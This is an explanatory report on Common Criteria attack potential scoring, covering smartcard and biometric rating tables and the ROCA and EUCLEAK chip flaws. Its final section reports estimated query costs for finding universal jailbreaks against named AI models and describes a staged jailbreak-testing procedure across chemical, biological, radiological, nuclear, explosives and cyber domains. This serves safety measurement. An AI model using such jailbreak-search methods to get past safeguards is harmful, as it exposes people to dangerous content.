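Small differences in judgement can change the result when a total is near a boundary. Suppose the expert needed five weeks for the power attack. The table gives 4 points for up to a month and 7 for up to two months, and the evaluators could reasonably choose a number in between. The drive would fail level 4 if they chose 5, for a total of 19, but pass if they chose 6, for a total of 20.

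Worked examples can help different laboratories make these choices in the same way. Japan's certification body, IPA, publishes a guide with attack scenarios and the calculation for each.

### Scoring a test at the highest level

The distinction between what an attack needs and what the evaluators used matters in a Polish case. In *The Proactive Face of Cybersecurity*, Andrukiewicz and Krawiec (2025) describe how their laboratory tested the software that authorises each signature in a service for signing documents electronically through a remote server. A European standard requires this software to meet level 5. They found no recognised catalogue of attacks on software for that level, so they had to design their own attacks and show that these were demanding enough.

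They took their points from CSPN, a French scheme for certifying products, whose table is close to the general one but has only two levels for equipment. In one test, they set up a fake version of the program that sends signing requests and used it to put messages into the system's queue. They gave this attack 7 points for taking more than a month, 8 for multiple experts, 11 for critical knowledge, 1 for easy access and 2 for specialised software. The total was 29, and the Beyond High band begins at 25. The general table gives 4 points for specialised equipment, which would have raised the total to 31.

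The 8 points for multiple experts are open to question. Andrukiewicz and Krawiec justify them by pointing to the complex software the attack required. Such software is evidence that the attack took skill, but not that it took experts in different fields. The total would still be 27 with a single expert.

The 11 points for critical knowledge matter much more. The laboratory awarded them because its testers had read the source code to look for weaknesses. But evaluators are supposed to find the minimum attack potential an attacker would need, and the testers' use of the source code does not prove that an attacker would need it. Without those points, the attack would score 18. An outsider without the source code would probably take longer, which would add some points, but the total might still be below 25. A successful attack scoring 22, for example, would disprove the claim to level 5, whereas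 one scoring 29 would not.

This also limits what evaluators can learn from an unsuccessful attack. If software withstands an attack that scores 29, they know only that one demanding attack doesn't work. They still have to look for attacks with lower scores, because the product could fail the evaluation if any of those succeeds.

### Motive, likelihood and harm

The methodology defines attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation, but the table has no points for motivation. The manufacturer considers motivation earlier, when deciding which attackers the product should resist. A highly motivated attacker will probably find the necessary skills and equipment, and a skilled attacker with little interest in the target may not attack it. A manufacturer that expects determined attackers can therefore claim a higher level of resistance. A protection profile, which is a reusable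 set of security requirements for one type of product, can also include an explicit measure of motivation if its writers know enough about where the product will be used.

The score also doesn't measure how much harm a successful attack would do. The power attack scores 18 whether the drive holds holiday photos or the names of police informants. The methodology treats the value of what a product protects as subjective because it depends largely on the owner. The certificate shows only how much attack effort the drive can withstand, so buyers have to decide for themselves which level they need. A police force might well insist on level 5, while the owner of the photos might be happy with level 2.

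The points also don't measure how likely an attack is to succeed on each attempt. Suppose the power attack worked on only one drive in a thousand because of a rare manufacturing defect. A thief with a single stolen drive would almost certainly fail, yet the attempt would take the same time, skill, knowledge and equipment as if it worked on every drive. The basic calculation has no factor for the chance of success. Evaluators can argue that a low chance justifies a different rating, but they have no table for converting it into points.

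## How the score was adapted for smartcards and biometric sensors

The general attack potential table scores an attack only up to its first success, which leaves out the effort of repeating it, an important factor for smartcards. A laboratory might need months to work out how to get past the PIN on a payment card, after which a thief with the laboratory's notes might do it to a stolen card in an afternoon. Organisations that rely on smartcard certificates need to know how hard both steps are, according to ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), the rating guide for smartcards under the EU's certification scheme.

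Extracting a secret key from one smartcard can also compromise a whole class of cards, because they often share the same key, as O'Donoghue notes in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (2026). Card issuers often cannot fix this with an update.

The Common Criteria methodology once gave separate scores for discovering an attack and for repeating it. Version 3.1 dropped the distinction, but smartcard evaluators kept it, as Common Criteria's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2013) explains.

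### Separate points for finding and repeating

Identification is the work of creating an attack and showing that it works on the product. Exploitation is the work of repeating it on another copy. Evaluators score both and add the two scores.

| Factor | Points for identification | Points for exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for under an hour, 1 for under a day, 2 for under a week, 3 for under a month, 5 for over a month, 6 for over four months | 0 for under an hour, 3 for under a day, 4 for under a week, 6 for under a month, 8 for over a month, 10 for over four months |
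| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 2, expert 5, multiple experts 7 | Layman 0, proficient 2, expert 4, multiple experts 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 2, sensitive 4, critical 6, Critical+ 9 | Public 0, restricted 2, sensitive 3, critical 5, Critical+ not practical |
| Samples needed | 0 for under 10, 1 for under 30, 2 for under 100, 3 for over 100 | 0 for under 10, 2 for under 30, 4 for under 100, 6 for over 100 |
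| Equipment | None 0, standard 1, specialised 3, bespoke 5, multiple bespoke 7 | None 0, standard 2, specialised 4, bespoke 6, multiple bespoke 8 |
| Open samples | Public or not needed 0, restricted 2, sensitive 5, critical 9 | Not allowed |

A day's work scores one point in identification but three in exploitation. This seems reasonable, because an attacker has to repeat the exploitation work on every card. A laboratory takes about three person-months to test a new chip at level 5, so evaluators can award the points for an attack that takes more than four months only if they can estimate its full length from their measurements.

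Equipment that costs up to €10,000 normally counts as standard, and anything over €200,000 as bespoke. A high-end graphics card is standard, while a high-end laser workstation is specialised.

The number of samples replaces the window of opportunity. It also partly reflects the chance of success, which the general table leaves out. If an attack works on only some cards, the attacker has to try several, and this raises the score. Above a certain number of cards, the attack counts as "not practical". For a product with *n* copies, the limits are:

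- **Identification:** 2,000 samples or *n* / (1 + (log *n*)²), whichever is lower
- **Exploitation:** 500 samples or *n* / (1 + (log *n*)³), whichever is lower

With 20,000 copies, the limits are 1,025 and 248. If an attack works on one card in a thousand, a thief would need about 1,000 cards on average, which is above the exploitation limit however many cards exist. Evaluators would treat the product as resistant to that attack even at the highest level.

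The smartcard bands start higher than the general ones because the total covers two phases. For example, a card needs 16 points instead of 10 to count as resisting Basic attack potential.

| Attack potential the card resists | Smartcard score | Highest level it can meet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–15 | None |
| Basic | 16–20 | 2 |
| Enhanced-Basic | 21–24 | 3 |
| Moderate | 25–30 | 4 |
| High | 31 or more | 5 |

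### What a published script changes

Evaluators assume that whoever finds an attack writes a step-by-step script, and that a different attacker then uses it. They assume this even if nobody has published anything. ENISA calls this assumption a worst case, since rival criminal gangs might not share a profitable method.

The contents of the script add no further points. If finding the attack required a confidential design document, the script includes the relevant facts, so the second attacker doesn't need the document. The same applies to complex software that the first attacker wrote.

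Suppose a laser pulse at the right spot and moment makes a payment card skip its PIN check. An expert takes five weeks to find that spot and moment, using a specialised laser and a restricted document and destroying 40 cards. With the expert's script and a similar laser, a proficient attacker can then bypass the PIN check on a stolen card in a few hours.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
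|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Five weeks: 5 | A few hours: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted: 2 | Only the script: 0 |
| Samples needed | 40 cards: 2 | One card: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| **Total** | **17** | **9** |

The sum is 26, so the card can meet level 4 but not level 5.

Suppose a second card has a PIN check whose timing varies from copy to copy. The script is less useful, and an expert needs three weeks with each stolen card. Exploitation rises to 14 points and the total to 31, enough for level 5. The general table would give both attacks 24 points, because the discovery is equally hard and the extra three weeks leave the total time under two months.

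The total can still hide how easy an attack is to repeat. An attack with 24 points for identification and 2 for exploitation also totals 26, but a layman with a cheap card reader could repeat it in under an hour. Once a script was available, a bank would probably worry much more about this attack than about the laser attack. Evaluators document the two phases separately, but the level depends only on the total.

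The guide is stricter about master keys. If identification reveals a secret key that every card shares, exploitation earns no points, because the script already contains the key. Even an attack that needed over a month, multiple experts, critical knowledge, more than 100 cards and several kinds of bespoke equipment would score only 28, too little for level 5. Manufacturers therefore have a strong reason to give each card its own key.

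Individual keys also limit how long an attack remains useful. If the issuer blocks a lost card within days, a thief who needs a week to extract its key gains nothing. A shared key might remain useful for three to five years, roughly how long a generation of cards stays in use.

### Open samples

An open sample is a test specimen with protections removed or secrets disclosed. Evaluators might receive a chip that runs any test program they choose, or a card whose key they already know. Open samples speed up testing but make the attack easier than it would be for a real attacker.

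The laser attack shows why evaluators ask for an open sample. Without one, they would have to try many combinations of beam width, energy, position and timing on the real card, which might disable itself whenever it detected an attempt. On an open sample, they can run their own program and scan the chip for weak spots without losing a card each time. They then check whether the attack works on the real product. If they know the key, they can also check a partly extracted key against it and estimate how long the rest would take to extract.

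Evaluators calculate the score twice to correct for the help an open sample gives them. First, they estimate what the attack would take without one. Then they score the effort they actually spent and add points for how hard it would be for an attacker to obtain such a sample. The lower total normally counts.

Suppose an open sample cuts the expert's work on the first payment card from five weeks to two, and the number of cards needed from 40 to fewer than ten. The identification score then falls from 17 points to 13. Without a correction, the total would be 22, and the card would seem to meet only level 3.

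| Calculation | Identification | Open sample | Exploitation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without an open sample (estimate) | 17 | 0 | 9 | 26 |
| With a sensitive open sample | 13 | 5 | 9 | 27 |
| With a restricted open sample | 13 | 2 | 9 | 24 |

If the manufacturer supplies only a few open samples, under strict contracts, they count as sensitive, the lower total is 26, and the card keeps level 4. If it gives them to any company that signs a nondisclosure agreement, they count as restricted, and the card drops to level 3. The manufacturer's control over its samples can therefore affect the result as much as the chip's design does. Giving samples to authorised laboratories and certifiers does not lower the rating.

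An attacker might also find a substitute for an open sample in what ENISA calls a "sibling product", another product on the market that uses similar technology with fewer protections. The manufacturer has to analyse this possibility whenever evaluators use a feature of an open sample, and the points fall if a sibling offers the same feature.

The estimate without an open sample is less certain because nobody has carried out the attack that way. ENISA expects the totals with and without the sample to be close and requires further analysis if they aren't. Evaluators who underestimate how much the sample helped could fail a product unfairly.

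Overestimating can matter too. The attack counts as not practical if it would be impractical without the sample, the sample isn't public, and the manufacturer formally states that users cannot reach the same function on products in the field. The second total is then ignored, so the rating depends heavily on the estimate and the manufacturer's statement being right.

Laboratories may not routinely request open samples. They must first describe the attack they plan to test and estimate both totals, and the certification body and the manufacturer must agree.

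### Who maintains the ratings

Government certifiers, laboratories and manufacturers developed the smartcard table together. The 2013 edition credits agencies from France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Britain, and two expert groups, the International Security Certification Initiative and the JIL Hardware Attacks Subgroup (JHAS). Its revision history goes back to 2002, and the rules on open samples date from 2007.

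The table is now part of the European Common Criteria-based cybersecurity certification scheme, or EUCC. The EU adopted version 2 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), which took effect on December 29, 2025. Certifications already under way can continue with the earlier version.

Version 2 changed little. It clarified who may see "Critical+" information, which only a few people at the manufacturer know, and referred to new guidance for products built on certified chips. It follows the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), so these changes took 22 months to reach EU law.

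The definitions have changed more since 2013 than the points have. The time, expertise and knowledge scores are the same, apart from the points added for attacks that take over four months. The 2013 edition rated source code as critical simply because it was source code, but evaluators now rate information by how well the manufacturer protects it. A proficient attacker is now someone who can follow an established procedure and adjust its settings, and an expert is someone who can devise or adapt an attack, or operate equipment that can't be learned from a manual alone.

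A score can also fall without a new edition. When certifiers decide that a new attack technique has matured, they stop awarding points for the time and skill that went into inventing it. According to the Joint Interpretation Library, JHAS coordinates these decisions so that different countries use the same date. If the expert had spent three of the five weeks developing the laser technique itself, the payment card's total would fall from 26 to 24 once the technique matured, and the unchanged card would lose level 4. Under the European Commission's regulation, a change in the threat can lead to a reassessment, and the certification body should withdraw the certificate if the product fails.

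Manufacturers can challenge a particular rating before certification, and the certification body decides if the parties can't agree.

The points are public, but many details of the attacks are not. ENISA publishes only outlines and refers readers to the certification bodies for fuller descriptions and example ratings. Members of the GlobalPlatform expert group that O'Donoghue chairs must sign a nondisclosure agreement. This secrecy keeps instructions away from criminals, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether laboratories rate similar attacks alike than to check the arithmetic.

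A different group maintains the table for larger hardware with a protective enclosure, such as payment terminals. In that table, an expert needed for both phases adds 5 points, compared with 9 on a smartcard, so totals from the two tables are not comparable. Evaluators also measure time differently, in hours of labour. ENISA tells them to divide unattended machine time by three, because a computer can work 24 hours a day and a person about eight.

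O'Donoghue says evaluators also use the smartcard method on products it was not designed for, because few established alternatives exist. Many connected devices have individual keys and regular updates, and their owners worry more about remote attacks than about laser attacks. His group is working on ratings for software attacks and lists AI agents as a new topic under the factor for time needed to find and exploit a weakness.

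### Fake fingers and error rates

Biometric sensors create a different problem because they sometimes make mistakes when nobody is trying to fool them. A fingerprint reader may occasionally accept a stranger who touches it. This attack would score close to zero because it takes no skill, preparation or equipment. If a reader failed its evaluation whenever an attack with that score succeeded, no fingerprint reader could pass.

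ISO/IEC 19989-1, the framework for evaluating biometric products under Common Criteria (ISO/IEC, 2020), adds two kinds of test. One measures how well the product tells people apart, including strangers who make no special effort to impersonate a user. The other measures how well it detects presentation attacks, such as someone using a fake finger. A binding annex covers attack potential for these products.

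Two error rates measure how well a sensor detects fakes. The attack presentation classification error rate is the share of attempts with one type of fake that the sensor classifies as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate is the share of genuine attempts that it classifies as attacks. Testers need both because a sensor that rejected every finger, real or fake, would make no errors of the first kind.

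Measuring each type of fake separately can reveal a serious weakness that a good average would hide. Suppose testers make ten types of fake finger and try each one 100 times. Nine types never work, but the tenth works 40 times. The sensor has accepted only 4% of all attempts, yet an attacker who knows how to make the tenth type will succeed 40% of the time.

ISO/IEC 30107-3 (ISO/IEC, 2024), the standard for testing the detection of such attacks, explains how this fits into a Common Criteria evaluation. The product first has to achieve an acceptable error rate against a standard set of fakes. Evaluators then try to defeat it with any fake they can devise within the attack potential for the claimed level. If they can build a "golden fake" that reliably gets through, the product fails, however well it did in the first test.

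Evaluators can look for such a fake in two phases, first trying many fakes and then running much more extensive tests on the ones that worked. A fake counts as successful if its error rate in the second phase exceeds a chosen threshold. If it doesn't, evaluators should still try to improve the recipe or how they present the fake.

The strictest threshold is zero, so a single further success is enough to exceed it, and the result depends heavily on the number of attempts. A fake that works 2% of the time has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten further attempts and a 98% chance in 200, by the same formula as for repeated jailbreak attempts. ISO/IEC suggests that evaluators report both the threshold and the number of tests.

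ISO/IEC 30107-3 has separate measures for error rates at a given attack potential, which is a rating of the effort an attack takes. Suppose a face reader is fooled by 1% of attempts with a printed photo that anyone could make, and by 60% of attempts with a mask that takes an expert several weeks to make. An average of the two rates would depend mostly on how often the testers tried each attack. Reporting the rates separately shows that the face reader is fairly strong against casual attackers and weak against a determined expert.

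An attacker's chance of success also depends on the limit on attempts. If the reader asks for a PIN after five failures, and the attempts are independent, the photo has about a 5% chance of getting someone in and the mask about 99%. The standard therefore requires evaluators to describe how many attempts the product allows and what it does after the last failure.

Testers of biometric sensors receive some help that resembles an open sample, such as a print from a willing volunteer. A fake finger made from that print is likely to be better than one made from a print on a glass, which may be all a thief has. Evaluators have to report where the print came from and how much effort the fake took, but they may leave the instructions for making it out of the public version of their report.

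The tests for fakes leave out a few known weaknesses that are hard to examine. Close relatives can have similar features, and some people naturally resemble many others, but laboratories would struggle to find enough of these people to test. ISO/IEC notes that testers may come across them by chance while measuring ordinary recognition errors, and should then use what they learn in the vulnerability analysis.

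Attackers can also bypass the sensor and feed false data directly into the system. ISO/IEC's working draft *Biometric data injection attack detection* would extend attack ratings to this case. Under one of its annexes, whether a product passes would depend on the discovery of a weakness, its exploitation and the rating of the attack.

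## What attack potential scores miss

A Common Criteria certificate can be misleading even if the laboratory followed the rules. The evaluators may have given an attack too many points or never found it, or the attack may have been outside the scope of the evaluation. Two flaws in the software that the German company Infineon supplies with its security chips went unnoticed through years of evaluation at high levels, and they help show which of these problems matters most.

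Manufacturers often advertise an evaluation assurance level (EAL) from 1 to 7. Each EAL is a package that combines an AVA_VAN level with requirements for design documents, testing and development controls. A plus sign means that the manufacturer added something to the package. For smartcard chips, the addition is often the highest AVA_VAN level.

### ROCA

An RSA encryption key depends on two large secret prime numbers. Their product is public, and anyone who can work out the primes from it can calculate the private key. In 2017, researchers announced that an Infineon library chose primes with a structure that made them much easier to find. CRoCS, the Czech research group that discovered the flaw, reports on its web page *ROCA* that devices with EAL5+ certificates had contained it since at least 2012.

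According to Help Net Security's *Vulnerability in code library allows attackers to work out private RSA keys*, the researchers estimated that one processor core could work out a 1,024-bit key in less than three months in the worst case, and a 2,048-bit key in less than 100 years. The average time is half the worst case, and attackers can divide the work among many cores, so 1,000 cores would need an average of about 18 days or less for a 2,048-bit key. SecurityWeek's *Experts Find Faster Way to Exploit Infineon Chip Crypto Flaw* reported that other researchers soon found a faster method.

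The security company RSA's commentary *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017) pointed out that the attacker needs only the public key and computing time. An attack potential score barely reflects this advantage. The smartcard table gives no points for samples to any attack that needs fewer than ten, so an attack that needs one stolen card gets the same samples score as one that needs no card. But a thief has to steal a card from each victim, while a ROCA attacker could work through a list of public keys remotely.

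It is less clear whether the evaluators should have caught the flaw. AVA_VAN excludes mathematical weaknesses in an encryption algorithm, but the RSA algorithm was sound, and the weakness was in how Infineon's library chose primes for it. A laboratory could have confirmed that the library produced valid keys without checking whether anyone could guess how it had chosen the primes.

Certificates can at least show this boundary. In its certification report for a newer Infineon chip, BSI (2025), Germany's federal cybersecurity office, states that it did not rate the strength of the cryptographic algorithms. The report also shows which key generation functions choose the primes, and whether Infineon's method follows a public standard or is its own.

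### EUCLEAK

The second flaw affected the YubiKey 5, a small device that people use to log in to their accounts. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed how to copy the secret key from one. The Infineon chip inside uses a fresh secret number for each digital signature, and an attacker who learns one of these numbers can calculate the permanent key. The time the chip took for one step of signing depended on the number, and Roche could measure the variation from the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

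An attacker needs a few minutes with the opened device and, for many accounts, the owner's password. Roche estimated that the equipment cost about €10,000, including a computer. He also used an oscilloscope that added about €30,000, but was confident that a cheaper one would have worked. Recovering the key from the measurements took about 24 hours, and he thought better software could cut this to less than an hour.

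Finding the attack took much longer. The project lasted two years, with long pauses and at least one failed approach. Roche first studied a cheap smartcard with a similar chip, on which he could load keys he had chosen and watch how the chip handled them. The card was effectively an open sample that anyone could buy.

The flaw had existed for at least 14 years. By Roche's count, the chips and the vulnerable part of the library had been through about 80 evaluations at AVA_VAN level 4 or 5.

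### A failure of search

Scoring both attacks with the smartcard table is one way to check whether the points were at fault. The ratings below are illustrative and deliberately high. They assume that finding each attack took more than four months and experts in several fields, and that every phase required specialised equipment. For ROCA, they also assume a 2,048-bit key and 1,000 processor cores. Neither attack gets points for confidential knowledge or for samples.

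| Factor | ROCA | EUCLEAK |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find the attack | 6 | 6 |
| Expertise to find it | 7 | 7 |
| Equipment to find it | 3 | 3 |
| Time to repeat it | Under a month: 6 | Under a week: 4 |
| Expertise to repeat it | Expert: 4 | Expert: 4 |
| Equipment to repeat it | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
| **Total** | **30** | **28** |

Level 5 requires at least 31 points, so either attack would have disqualified a chip from that level. A less generous rating of EUCLEAK would assume one expert to find the attack, standard equipment, and a proficient attacker to repeat it within a day. The total would be 19 points, enough only for level 2. Evaluators using the table would have reached roughly the right answer if they had found the attack.

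The scope of the evaluations doesn't explain EUCLEAK either, because the vulnerable library was part of what the laboratories examined. They had access to its source code, which Roche did not. He became suspicious because the duration of a sensitive calculation varied. But he knew of no earlier attack of this kind on the method Infineon used, and he quotes other researchers who considered that method safe. The evaluators may have made the same assumption.

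If each of the 80 evaluations had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it is 0.95^80, or less than 2%. So either the chance was much lower than 5%, or the evaluations were not independent. There is good reason to think they were not. BSI's 2025 evaluation, for example, reused results from the previous year's and focused on changes to the methodology and guidance and on new penetration tests. Reusing results saves a lot of money, but an assumption that nobody questioned the first time can go unquestioned in every later evaluation.

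The laboratories also had less time, since they have to cover every kind of attack on a new chip in about three person-months. Roche could spend two years on one signature algorithm and drop the project whenever he got stuck.

### Certified products as a group

Two famous flaws cannot show how often certification fails. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) takes a broader approach, matching certificates to publicly known vulnerabilities. The project also helps people trace related certificates. Roche credits its website and BSI's as sources for his count of Infineon evaluations.

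Matching vulnerabilities to certificates is difficult because a certificate covers an exact version of a product, often under an obscure name. BSI's 2025 certificate covers chips with names such as IFX_CCI_00002Dh, while a vulnerability database might list only the consumer device that contains the chip. Even a correct match doesn't prove that the evaluators made a mistake, since the flaw might be in a part of the product they didn't examine, or might take more effort to exploit than the certificate covers.

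A product with no matches isn't necessarily secure either. The EUCLEAK flaw was more than a decade old in 2023, but a search that year would not have found it. The number of known flaws also depends on how many people look for them, and researchers probably spend more time on popular products. A comparison between certification levels would have to account for this to show that higher levels led to fewer flaws.

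### Adding ranks together

The points do not explain EUCLEAK, but they have their own weaknesses. The levels of each factor are ranks. An expert is more skilled than a proficient attacker, but nothing shows that the difference equals three points, or that three points of skill are equivalent to three points of time.

Suppose one attack takes an expert a month and another takes a proficient attacker three months, with everything else equal. In the general table, the first scores 6 + 4 = 10 and the second 3 + 10 = 13. If the table instead gave 10 points for an expert and 12 for multiple experts, rather than 6 and 8, the skill levels would stay in the same order, but the first attack would score 14 and count as harder than the second.

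Certifiers could reply that the points only need to be a workable convention. If experienced evaluators agree on which attacks are easy and which are hard, they can choose points that match those judgements and apply them consistently. This is a reasonable defence for smartcards, where laboratories and manufacturers have compared ratings for more than 20 years. It is weaker for a new type of product, because there are few agreed ratings to check the points against. Andrukiewicz and Krawiec describe agreeing on a shared set of values as "a non-trivial achievement".

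Even though the points for each level are fixed, evaluators can disagree about which level applies. Suppose two laboratories agree that an attack takes two months and a restricted document, and that access is unlimited. One thinks a proficient attacker could do it with standard equipment, and the other thinks it takes an expert with specialised equipment.

| Factor | First laboratory | Second laboratory |
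|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 7 | 7 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | 3 | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 |
| **Total** | **13** | **20** |
| Highest level the product can meet | 2 | 4 |

The laboratories differ by only one step on each of two factors, yet this moves the score across the entire Moderate band. Certification bodies try to prevent such results. BSI, for instance, monitors every evaluation in its scheme to keep procedures and ratings uniform. Outsiders have a hard time judging how well this works, because they rarely see two laboratories rate the same attack.

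The bands also let a single point decide whether a product passes. Any pass mark has this problem, and buyers would still need one if the bands were abolished. But a certificate could report the lowest score of any successful attack and the range of scores that the evaluators considered reasonable. A buyer would then know whether the product had passed comfortably or by one disputed point.

### When an attack becomes public

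A score also depends on what attackers already know. In *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*, Ruiz Gualda (2009) argued that real attackers were "two steps in front" of Common Criteria evaluations. He compared laboratories with limited resources to expert attackers with unlimited resources. At the two lowest levels, the methodology did not expect evaluators to know about particular conference papers or university theses, though attackers could read them.

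He thought the problem was worst for products that anyone can buy, because the laboratory is then competing with every buyer who looks for flaws. A laboratory can reproduce an attacker's position fairly well if the product is used only inside a guarded building, where attackers have trouble getting access or learning how it works.

Ruiz Gualda also pointed out that an evaluation can uncover a weakness without making the product any safer. If the attack that exploits the weakness scores above the claimed level, the manufacturer can leave it unfixed. If the attack scores below that level, the manufacturer may be able to avoid a repair by changing the assumptions about where customers will use the product.

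His slides offer an argument rather than data, but EUCLEAK later provided a good example of the mismatch. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) reports that the security company NCC Group reproduced the attack in two weeks, using equipment made in its own laboratory. The general table would have rated the attack very differently before and after publication.

| Factor | Before publication | After publication |
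|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | More than six months: 19 | Two weeks: 2 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
| **Total** | **30** | **13** |

The first column assumes that Roche's work took more than six months, not counting the pauses. If so, a product could have kept level 5 even if its evaluators had known about the attack, because 30 points is beyond the High band. After publication, the same product would be limited to level 2.

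The smartcard method largely avoids this problem because its evaluators score every attack as if the instructions were already available. If researchers are likely to publish their methods, the general table is a poor guide to how long a product will stay secure.

### How a certificate ages

Certification bodies accept that a rating can go out of date. BSI's 2025 certificate is valid for at most five years, because attack methods improve while the product stays the same. BSI advises reassessing the product regularly, for example once a year, if other evaluations or a customer's risk management depend on the result. The certificate's owner must report any vulnerability immediately, whoever found it, and BSI can revoke the certificate.

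EUCC gives manufacturers more responsibility for handling and disclosing vulnerabilities in certified products. Andrukiewicz and Krawiec report that manufacturers worry about these duties and about the fees and penalties for failing to meet them. The worry is understandable, but without such duties a manufacturer may have little reason to look for flaws in a product that is already certified.

Reassessment doesn't repair devices that people already own. Yubico switched YubiKeys to its own library in May 2024, but owners cannot update older keys. According to Roche, most devices with the affected Infineon library cannot be updated either. Heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that BSI issued new certificates for three Infineon products with corrected software. A BSI spokesperson told the news site that some products could be updated, while others might need to be handled through risk management.

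The outcomes for other certificates are harder to interpret. In a conference talk, *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2025), Roche listed nine new level 5 certificates that he said still covered vulnerable versions of the library. BSI's July 2025 certificate lets customers choose from four versions of the library that handles signatures. Three are on Roche's list of affected versions, and he lists the fourth as new. BSI nevertheless reports that no attack with High potential succeeded.

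These statements can both be true, because BSI's result holds only if customers follow the manufacturer's security instructions. The manuals for the three affected versions are dated four months after Roche reported the flaw to Infineon. They may explain how to avoid the flaw, but Infineon distributes them only through a secure server. A buyer of the finished product would have to find out which version it contains and whether the product's maker followed the instructions, and the certificate's level doesn't show either.

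This will remain an issue under the European scheme. BSI's *EUCC-3087-2026-04-0004* (2026) certifies another line of Infineon chips from Roche's list at AVA_VAN level 5. Readers can't tell from the level alone whether these chips have the flaw.

Not every product with an affected chip has the flaw, because large smartcard manufacturers often write their own libraries instead of using Infineon's. After Roche published his attack, BSI said that official German documents did not combine the chips with Infineon's library, according to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*.

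### Assurance levels or fixed tests

A high assurance level can also mean little if the evaluation assumes a weak attacker. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in 2002, after three years and millions of dollars of work. Matyáš's *Information technology security evaluation* explains that the security requirements assumed non-hostile, well-managed users and covered only accidental or casual attempts to break in. They also assumed that every connected computer was under the same management, which ruled out most ordinary uses of the internet, though many buyers presumably noticed only the level.

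The certified part can also be smaller than the product. *CRA Standards Unlocked* (2025), a slide presentation from Europe's standards bodies, CEN-CENELEC, warns manufacturers that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers a whole product for its entire life, but an EUCC certificate may cover only part of it. Manufacturers must close any gap before using the certificate to claim that the product complies with the act.

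The US scheme, the National Information Assurance Partnership, moved away from general assurance levels and now evaluates a product against a protection profile for its type, with the test activities specified in advance. Laboratories that run the same tests should get the same result, and they don't have to decide whether an attacker is proficient or expert. This makes evaluations easier to compare and limits the kind of disagreement shown in the two-laboratory example.

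The international agreement on recognising certificates has moved in the same direction. Since 2014 it has covered evaluations against shared protection profiles. It covers other evaluations only up to EAL2, plus an extra requirement for fixing flaws. The chips in BSI's 2025 certificate passed at EAL6, but countries outside the separate European agreement only have to recognise the result as EAL2. In effect, governments accept each other's results for standard tests more readily than each other's judgements about skilled attackers.

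Fixed tests find only what their designers thought to include. A test for variations in timing would have caught EUCLEAK at once, but nobody would have written one for a calculation that researchers considered safe. Free searches by skilled evaluators also missed it. Once Roche had published the attack, though, a standard test could check every similar chip cheaply, without relying on each laboratory to rediscover it. There is a good case for using fixed tests to check for known attacks and free searches to look for new ones.

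Laboratories that still use attack potential point to its record with smartcards. Andrukiewicz and Krawiec consider Common Criteria particularly effective for chips and credit it with improving the security of bank cards, passports and electronic signature devices. Their laboratory sells evaluations, so it has a financial interest in this view. But Roche, who has less reason to defend the system, also calls these evaluations the most thorough available. He strongly recommends that people keep using vulnerable devices rather than switch to ones without a secure chip.

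European industry continues to invest in high-level certification. In March 2026 the trade association Eurosmart announced two new sets of security requirements for chips, sponsored by Infineon and others, in *BSI-CC-PP-0084-V2-2026 and BSI-CC-PP-0125-2026* (Eurosmart, 2026). This shows that manufacturers still find the certificates useful, but a comparison of certified and uncertified chips would be stronger evidence of their value.

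### If AI does the expert's work

AI tools could make existing ratings go out of date faster, because many of the points come from time and expertise. In the generous rating of EUCLEAK, finding and repeating the attack scored a total of 28 points. If an AI tool let a proficient attacker find the attack in under a month and then repeat it, the score for finding it would drop from 16 to 8 and the score for repeating it from 12 to 10, for a total of 18. The same chip would drop from level 4 to level 2.

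Evaluators would also have to decide how to rate the tool. If anyone can subscribe to it, they have little reason to award extra points for it. If its developer offers it only to selected customers, it resembles bespoke equipment. Rating the equipment as bespoke in both phases would add 4 points, for a total of 22, and the chip would meet level 3 until the developer opened the tool to everyone.

Smartcard certifiers could treat an AI tool like any other new attack technique and agree on a date from which it counts as mature. If capable tools appeared every few months, certifiers would have to set these dates much more often, and a five-year certificate would be harder to justify.

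Laboratories can use the same tools as attackers. An AI system that checked every calculation in a library for variations in timing might have found EUCLEAK in the first evaluation, when correcting it would have been cheap. If laboratories and attackers get such a tool at the same time, it could make new products more secure, even though it makes chips already in use easier to attack.

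## Scoring attacks on AI safeguards by effort

People who test AI safeguards already measure some of the effort a jailbreak takes, but they report it in dollars or hours instead of attack potential points. The most detailed estimate is in dollars.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

Timm and colleagues estimate that in July 2026 an attacker who tried jailbreaks at random would have spent about $58 on queries, on average, to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

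They tested their 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided jailbreaks in stages. Each jailbreak first faced eight harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. If it worked on at least half of the requests in a domain, they tried it on 24 more. If it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on the domain's full set of 72. A jailbreak had to meet the 75% threshold on the full set to count as universal.

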